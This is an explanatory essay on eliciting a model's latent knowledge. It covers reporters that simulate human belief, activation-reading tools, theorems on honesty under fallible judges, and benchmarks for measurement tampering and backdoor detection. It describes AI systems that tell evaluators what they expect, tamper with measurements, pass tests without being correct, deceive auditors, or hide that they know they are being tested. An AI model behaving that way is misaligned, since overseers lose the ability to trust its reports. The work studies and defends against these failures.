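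But these texts state what is real, so the models didn't need anything they had learned in training, and any reader would know the cup's colour. The vault is harder because the predictor has inferred something that neither the footage nor a person reveals. The probes in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* involve learned knowledge, but they may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds. Steele and colleagues chose the target answers when they searched for the routers, so their results don't show what a label-free method would find.

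Farquhar and colleagues worry about simulated characters that are much harder than Anna to tell apart from the model. A very capable model might simulate agents that know as much as it does, or a near-copy of itself that is wrong only about the point in question. It might do this because working out what would follow if it were wrong is a useful way to reason. Farquhar and colleagues find it moderately plausible that a model stores its own knowledge in a distinctive way. If so, a method for finding that knowledge would have to look for what is distinctive about it, since consistency is a property of knowledge in general.

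### Could a tool that reads activations learn to say what people expect?

A researcher who looks inside a model faces a similar problem. Christiano and colleagues note that a researcher could find a neuron that represents "a human thinks there is a diamond" and mistake it for one that represents the diamond. Checking how the neuron relates to others might rule this out, but that is much harder if the concept is a complicated function of many neurons.

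Karvonen and colleagues trained activation oracles to read a model's activations automatically, but the oracles learn partly from questions with known answers. If people supplied those answers, they would fit an oracle that reports what people would say as well as one that reports what is true.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a more specific problem called text inversion. An oracle can use a model's activations to reconstruct the text the model was reading, then answer from that text alone. In the vault example, such an oracle would be a human simulator, because it would recover the footage and say what a viewer would conclude. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that a tool can pass existing tests using only the conversation transcript, and that such tools often report their own knowledge instead of that of the model they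 are reading.

Text inversion probably doesn't explain everything these tools find. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested three versions of each of four base models, one trained to conceal the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". The tools that read these 12 models were trained only on the base models. All three versions of a base model received the same user message, so the message could not reveal the word. The tools' explanations still named the right word at 14–27% of positions in the text, and named a word concealed by a different version at no more than 2.8%. This shows that a tool can find information that the user's message doesn't contain. But there was no common misconception about the hidden word that the tool could have reported instead.

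The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built don't learn from human answers. Training rewards the module that writes the description and the module that rebuilds the activation only for accurate reconstruction. It therefore gives no direct reward for agreeing with people, but it doesn't specifically reward truth either. The researchers note that training does not explicitly encourage faithful explanations.

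Suppose truth and human belief are unrelated, and each takes the value 1 or −1. Suppose also that truth shifts the activations by 1 unit along one direction and belief shifts them by 2 units along another.

| What the description includes | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Truth and belief | 0 |
| Belief only | 1² = 1 |
| Truth only | 2² = 4 |

A description with enough room would include both what is true and what people believe, which is an improvement on a probe that returns only one answer. If there is room for only one, training favours belief. The reward also doesn't determine what the words mean. If the first module used "true" for what people believe and "believed" for what is true, and the second module learned the same swap, the error would still be zero. A complete swap seems unlikely because both modules start as copies of the language model they read, but the reward wouldn't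 correct one.

A more likely problem is that the tool's explanations contain invented details. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training made explanations more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. Since the tool is a language model, it may well fill gaps with details people would find plausible. Chen slowed this increase by training the tool to describe a range of possible activations instead of a single one.

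A tool can also learn to leave things out. In Bersia and Gaintseva's experiment, the oracles that failed to name a concealed word had the same training procedure as those that succeeded, and only the model that supplied the activations was different. The failing oracles therefore developed a blind spot without anyone changing the training procedure to reward it.

Such a tool could therefore learn to produce text that matches what people expect, although these experiments don't show how often that happens. Developers already use the tools with some caution. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so, they checked those signs with independent methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's monitors now use tools that translate activations into text, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

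### Three findings that would change sceptics' minds

In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues listed three findings that would make them substantially more hopeful about label-free consistency methods. One was showing, from a model's internal mechanisms, that an agent encodes its own knowledge differently from knowledge it simulates. Steele and colleagues partly showed this when they found separate mechanisms for a character's belief and for reality as the text describes it, in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. A full demonstration would need to compare a character's beliefs with facts the model had learned or inferred for itself, and include characters who know about as much as the model.

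They also asked for a label-free training loss with a strong argument that it will find the agent's own knowledge. None of the losses covered so far meets this condition. Rewarding labels that predict one another can favour human belief, and rewarding accurate reconstruction preserves both signals without identifying either. The argument behind the Alignment Research Center's test for the normal reason is more promising, but nobody has yet turned the test into a usable loss.

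The remaining condition was an objective way to tell whether the features a method recovers include the agent's own knowledge. Researchers can check this when they have planted the knowledge themselves, as with the concealed words, but they have no equivalent check for what a model learned on its own. If removing a feature makes the model's answers much worse, the model uses that feature. But a model trained to predict human text also uses its representation of what people believe, so this test can't show that the feature is the model's own knowledge.

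## Checking answers against facts that people get wrong

The most direct way to separate truth from human belief is to find a question that people answer wrongly and train the reporter on the right answer. A direct translator will give that answer if the predictor represents it, while a reporter that simulates a mistaken person will not. But whoever supplied the right answer knew it, so a reporter that simulates the supplier will give it too. Friedl and colleagues prove that even perfect labels can fail to rule out such a simulator, though they don't show how likely this is. Experiments on whether training on checkable questions carries over to harder ones have had mixed results.

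### What one correct label rules out

Until 1846, astronomers had only inferred that Neptune existed, from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Then Johann Galle saw it through a telescope and corrected its calculated position by one degree. Friedl and colleagues use this to show how a better instrument can make a hidden fact observable. Suppose someone training a reporter at the time had used Galle's observation as a label.

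| Whose answers? | Is there a planet beyond Uranus? (labelled "yes") | Are there galaxies beyond the Milky Way? (no label) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who has never heard of the calculations | **No** | No |
| An astronomer who has seen Neptune but thinks the Milky Way is the whole universe | Yes | **No** |
| A direct translator whose predictor is right about both | Yes | Yes |

With this label, the reporter that simulates the uninformed person has a squared loss of 1, and the other two have a loss of zero. The simulated astronomer is still wrong about galaxies, but nobody in 1846 could have supplied a label that showed this.

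More labels can rule out the possibility that the answers predict the beliefs of someone who disagrees with the labeler, but not that they predict the labeler's own beliefs. Similarly, pairs of statements written by a designer can't expose a coherent simulation of that designer.

People can also get labels by waiting. If the photograph peels off the vault's camera after an hour, they can go back and label the earlier footage correctly. These labels rule out a reporter that simulates someone who saw only the earlier footage. But the predictor also forecasts the later footage, so a reporter can simulate someone who waited, and it will fail only on thefts that never come to light.

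Labels may still be enough if the labeler is sufficiently accurate, since a simulator of a labeler who makes no mistakes on the questions that matter would be harmless. Christiano and colleagues therefore spend much of their report on how accurate the labeler can become.

### Better judges and the simulators that survive them

They go through several sources of labels, each better than the one before. The Alignment Research Center later considered the sequence of judges in the last row.

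| Who supplies the labels | Simulator that the labels rule out | Simulator that survives |
|---|---|---|
| A viewer, on easy questions | None that gets easy questions right | An ordinary viewer |
| The person who operated the vault | The ordinary viewer | A viewer who checks for every trick an operator could think of |
| People with AI assistants | Unaided people | People with the best understanding that assistants could give them on the available budget |
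| Judges H(1) to H(N), each better than the last | Any one of these judges, if each label records who gave it | A model of how all the labels came about |

The operator's labels have a small drawback. The operator's trick will sometimes fool the predictor as well as the viewer, and the direct translator will then get the answer wrong. But a simulator that makes the best inferences it can from the predicted footage also fails in these cases, so they give neither reporter an advantage.

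The budget limits what people can learn with AI help, because Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only slightly more resources than training the predictor alone. They compare a future model that predicts how proteins fold with one that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The explaining model could easily need much more training. If so, the predictor would learn things that assistants trained within that budget could not teach anyone.

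Imitative generalisation is a speculative way round this. A search procedure looks for the changes to people's picture of the world that would let them make the best predictions, so they need not wait to discover those changes themselves. People could then use the improved picture to operate the vault and label what happened. These labels would expose a simulator of people who had learned only through ordinary science.

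However, the picture that predicts best may not include anything people recognise as a diamond. A person could use it to forecast every pixel of the footage and still not know how to answer "Is the diamond there?" Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens giving us the code of a simulation we live in. People might take tens of thousands of years to discover the rules themselves, but perhaps only a few years to find familiar objects in code they could run and watch. The designer would still need to explain how people would recognise the right match between the code and the objects, which is the original problem.

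Extrapolating from weaker to stronger judges is also difficult because a designer can measure the weaker judges' mistakes only by comparing their answers with those of the best judge available. If H(4) is the best, the measured error rates of H(1), H(2) and H(3) might fall from 40% to 20% to 10%, and H(4) will have no measured errors by definition. This trend would appear to lead to the truth even if all four judges overlooked the same kind of tampering.

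Some winners of the Alignment Research Center's prize proposed improving the predictor in small steps instead. For a very simple predictor, translating its knowledge directly may be the easiest way to answer questions. If updating the translator for a slightly better predictor takes 5 units of complexity and switching to a human simulator takes 100, training should keep the translator at every step. The center's counterexample is a predictor that at some point switches to a completely different way of predicting. Translating the new method might take 300 units, so simulating a person for that part would be simpler. The resulting reporter would translate some of the predictor's knowledge and simulate a person for the rest.

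A designer could also build an artificial world and read the correct labels from its code. The center doubts that anyone can build simulations realistic enough for this. Even if someone could, a reporter that translates directly inside the simulation might still answer with what people would believe when it is used outside.

### Wrong labels favour the simulator

A human simulator copies its person's mistakes, so wrong labels count only against the direct translator. How much this matters depends on what else training prefers. Suppose training adds a complexity penalty to the loss on the labels, as in the recipe for penalties on size and time. Let e be the number of wrong labels, each of which costs the direct translator a loss of 1. If the complexity penalty is λ times a reporter's size, with size T for the translator and S for the simulator, the translator wins when

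e + λT < λS, or e < λ(S − T)

If the right-hand side is 20, the translator still wins with up to 19 wrong labels. That is an error rate of 0.19% with 10,000 labels, but only 0.0019% with a million. If the simulator is smaller than the translator, the right-hand side is negative and the translator loses even when every label is correct.

This is why Christiano and colleagues worry more about which reporter training prefers than about mistakes in the data. They suggest several ways to reduce the damage from mistakes:

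- Penalise an answer only if a person finds it clearly worse than some alternative. The honest answer then doesn't have to match a person's arbitrary choice of words.
- Train an AI critic to point out how the person might be wrong. If the person becomes unsure, leave the question out.
- Look for the few labels that most influence how the reporter answers confusing questions, then check them again or discard them.
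- Use training methods that need fewer labels, as long as the methods don't themselves favour the simulator.

They think an error rate as low as one in a billion may be achievable with enough care. But leaving out every question a person might get wrong would leave truth and predicted human belief tied again. The designer needs questions that ordinary people get wrong but someone else can answer with near certainty, and these may be rare.

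### A causal model with a fallible judge

Friedl and colleagues turn this argument into theorems using causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, arrows run from variables to whatever they affect, and some variables represent an AI agent's decisions and rewards. In one example, an agent receives temperature, rainfall and wind measurements and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward, because the developers don't observe sunshine and so can't reward an answer for matching it.

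Let Y be the fact in question, E the judge's verdict and o what the agent observes. The definitions of truthfulness, honesty and evaluation simulation then give three possible answers:

- truthful: the actual value of Y
- honest: the y that maximises P_A(Y = y | o)
- evaluation simulator: the y that maximises P(E = y | o)

P_A is the probability in the agent's own model of the world. The first two answers can differ because the agent lacks information or because it has a bad model of the world. Friedl and colleagues illustrate both cases with football referees. In the first case, a referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and honestly repeats one of their rare mistakes. In the second, a referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes someone has bribed them, and honestly overrules a correct call.

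Friedl and colleagues show that a capable enough agent's honest answers are true, provided that the agent's observations leave only one possible value of Y. Such an agent then gives the true value a probability above one half, so its best guess is correct. Without this condition, even a perfect reasoner can be wrong, as it sometimes would be in the first referee's position.

Their next two theorems are about the judge. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the judge's verdict and 0 otherwise.

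Theorem 5.1 covers a judge who makes learnable mistakes in training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the judge's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Suppose an agent checks code for an engineer and detects a timing fault that the engineer misses 80% of the time. Calling the code faulty earns an average reward of 0.2 and calling it correct earns 0.8, so an agent that maximises its reward calls the code correct. Under the theorem's assumptions, an agent this capable must have an accurate model of the world, so it gives the wrong answer even though that model implies the right one.

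If the engineer missed the fault only 30% of the time, the honest answer would earn 0.7 and win. Occasional mistakes are therefore harmless under this reward. They may not be under the log loss that developers commonly use to train language models, which scores a probability instead of a single answer. A simulator that gives a 70% chance that the engineer will call the code faulty has an average loss of

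−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61

while a direct translator that is 99% sure of the fault has a loss of

−0.7 ln 0.99 − 0.3 ln 0.01 ≈ 1.39

With log loss, then, even a predictable minority of mistakes favours the simulator.

Theorem 5.2 covers a judge who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training set contains only code that the engineer judges correctly, telling the truth and predicting the engineer's judgment earn the same reward, so training may produce an agent that does either.

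Correct labels on faults that the engineer misses would rule out an agent that predicts this engineer, but they would have to come from a better engineer or a testing tool. The theorem then applies to the new judge, unless that judge never makes a mistake.

### What the theorems assume

Theorem 5.2 assumes that the training method is indifferent between the two agents. Friedl and colleagues define this to mean that, as far as the developers know, training may produce either one. The theorem is therefore about what developers can guarantee, and its assumption already contains much of its conclusion. If the developers knew that their method favoured simple agents and that the honest agent was simpler, the method would not be indifferent and the theorem would not apply.

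The abstract makes the broader claim that no training strategy that depends only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent. This seems to go further than the theorem, because a method can judge agents only by their behaviour and still favour one of two that behave identically in training. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, may well do this. But nobody has shown that it favours honest agents, so developers still lack that guarantee.

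The other assumptions mostly make the agent's task easier. The agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, each question is about the value of one variable, and the agent is never wrong about what it observes. The judge also reasons from a correct model of the world, an assumption that Friedl and colleagues call overly optimistic.

Theorem 5.1 also requires that the agent's answer affect only its reward. A weather reporter fits this condition better than an AI system that operates a vault, because the vault system's decisions change what happens to the diamond.

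These results mostly don't cover methods that read a model's internals. The reward can depend only on parts of the environment that the developers observe, and the theorems don't rule out telling the two agents apart by how they compute their answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback in future work.

Only experiments can show how often training produces the wrong agent.

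### Transfer from easy questions to hard ones

In the most encouraging experiments, models trained on easy questions do well on hard ones. Hase and colleagues (2024) found that training on easy data often prepared a model for hard questions about as well as training on hard data did. Sun and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained to score answers to easy problems could generalise to harder ones.

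More detailed tests have been less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty from the past results of thousands of language models on six sets of questions. They used a formula from educational testing, in which a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

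A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% if its ability is one unit higher and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower.

Researchers sorted each set of questions into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained a model on one group and tested it on the others. They repeated this with seven models of up to 14 billion parameters. Training mostly helped with groups of similar difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, training on the easiest group helped with nearby groups but much less with those from about the middle of the range upwards. When the training and test questions differed enough in difficulty, training sometimes made a model less accurate.

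This weakens the case for relying on easy labels, but it doesn't directly test the human simulator. Kordi and colleagues measured difficulty for models, which had little to do with difficulty for people. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the number of reasoning steps had a correlation of −0.08 with difficulty for models. A model that fails on their hardest questions may lack the knowledge to answer them. The concern in the vault example is the opposite, that the predictor has information people lack and the reporter fails to state it.

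The optimistic results have a similar gap, because a model can do well on hard school questions by being good at the subject, without having to choose between the truth and a common mistake. A better test would use questions that the model can answer and people predictably get wrong. The models that answer wrongly for Bob come closer to this test, and probes trained on easy questions did fairly well on them, but Bob's mistakes were artificial.

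### Detecting tampered measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built tests in which a model has to choose between what happened and what the evidence appears to show. In one test, short Python programs imitate the vault. A protector and a robber change the contents of a list that initially contains a diamond, then three measurements check whether the list contains something shiny enough, something hard enough and something called "Diamond".

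In one program, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the other two measurements so they always report a diamond. The robber takes the real diamond, but all three measurements are still positive. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive.

They generated 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements always matched the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% were fake positives and 40% were real positives. The model learned to predict the measurements in both sets, but the detection methods had no access to the truth about the untrusted programs. A detector that predicts the measurements corresponds to the human simulator. It is right about every trusted program and wrong about every fake positive.

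The most successful method on several datasets used examples where tampering had only partly worked. If one measurement shows a diamond and another doesn't, something has probably interfered with them. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish these cases from trusted ones, hoping it would also detect tampering that falsified all three measurements.

| Dataset | What the model has to judge | Result |
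|---|---|---|
| Python vault | Whether the diamond is still there | Four methods beat the simple ones |
| Stories about an AI told to make a profit | Whether it made the money or deceived the auditor | The probe for tampering did best, but was far from perfect |
| Texts edited according to a list of rules | Whether the last rule applied | The probe for tampering beat the simple methods, but fell well short of one trained on true labels |
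| Programs with test results | Whether the program is correct or only passes its tests | No method closed much of the gap to a probe trained on true labels |

The paper is inconsistent about the vault. It reports in one place that the four methods came close to a probe trained on true labels, and in another that they did not.

In the stories, some detectors trained on trusted cases did worse than chance, ranking fake positives above real ones, because they had learned a feature from the checkable cases that was reversed in the others. Detectors trained on checkable cases may therefore fail on other cases, but this result doesn't show that the detectors had learned to predict an auditor's beliefs.

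The last dataset resembles Friedl and colleagues' example about code. In one case, a function should add two numbers but instead doubles the first, so it passes tests that add 1 to 1 and 2 to 2 but fails almost all others. The trusted set contained only functions of up to four lines. The poor results may reflect the models more than the methods, because the model used here had 2 billion parameters and struggled to predict which tests would pass.

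In a 2023 forum post, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, the same team argues that tampering should be easier to detect than human error in general. Measurements that nobody has interfered with are good enough to settle the question, so the designer has to worry only about interference. The post contrasts this with work at OpenAI that trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, where rewarding the strong model for being confident helped only sometimes. The team thinks that confidence and consistency are not enough when "what humans think" is more salient than the truth, which it considers very likely in models trained on human text.

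The argument depends on having measurements that settle the question. A reader of *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the team's post announcing the datasets, objected that nobody can build such measurements for most of the important tasks people want advanced AI to do. The objection seems right for tasks such as judging a long-term plan, where people may still be wrong after reading an untampered report. It is less of a problem for the diamond, which someone can weigh and inspect.

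A newer method, from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), also uses trusted data but looks for any unusual cause of an output. It measures how far a model's behaviour on a new case depends on the same learned weights as its behaviour on trusted cases. It detected backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) in language models with an AUROC of at least 0.98, and it also worked when someone had disguised the model's activations to defeat other detectors. But *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* found no detector that worked across all its models and tasks.

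A human simulator is harder to catch with this method than a backdoor, because the simulator relies on normal-looking footage whether or not a theft has happened. The designer would have to apply the method to the predictor instead, as in the test for the normal reason. The backdoor results don't show whether the method would detect tampering there.
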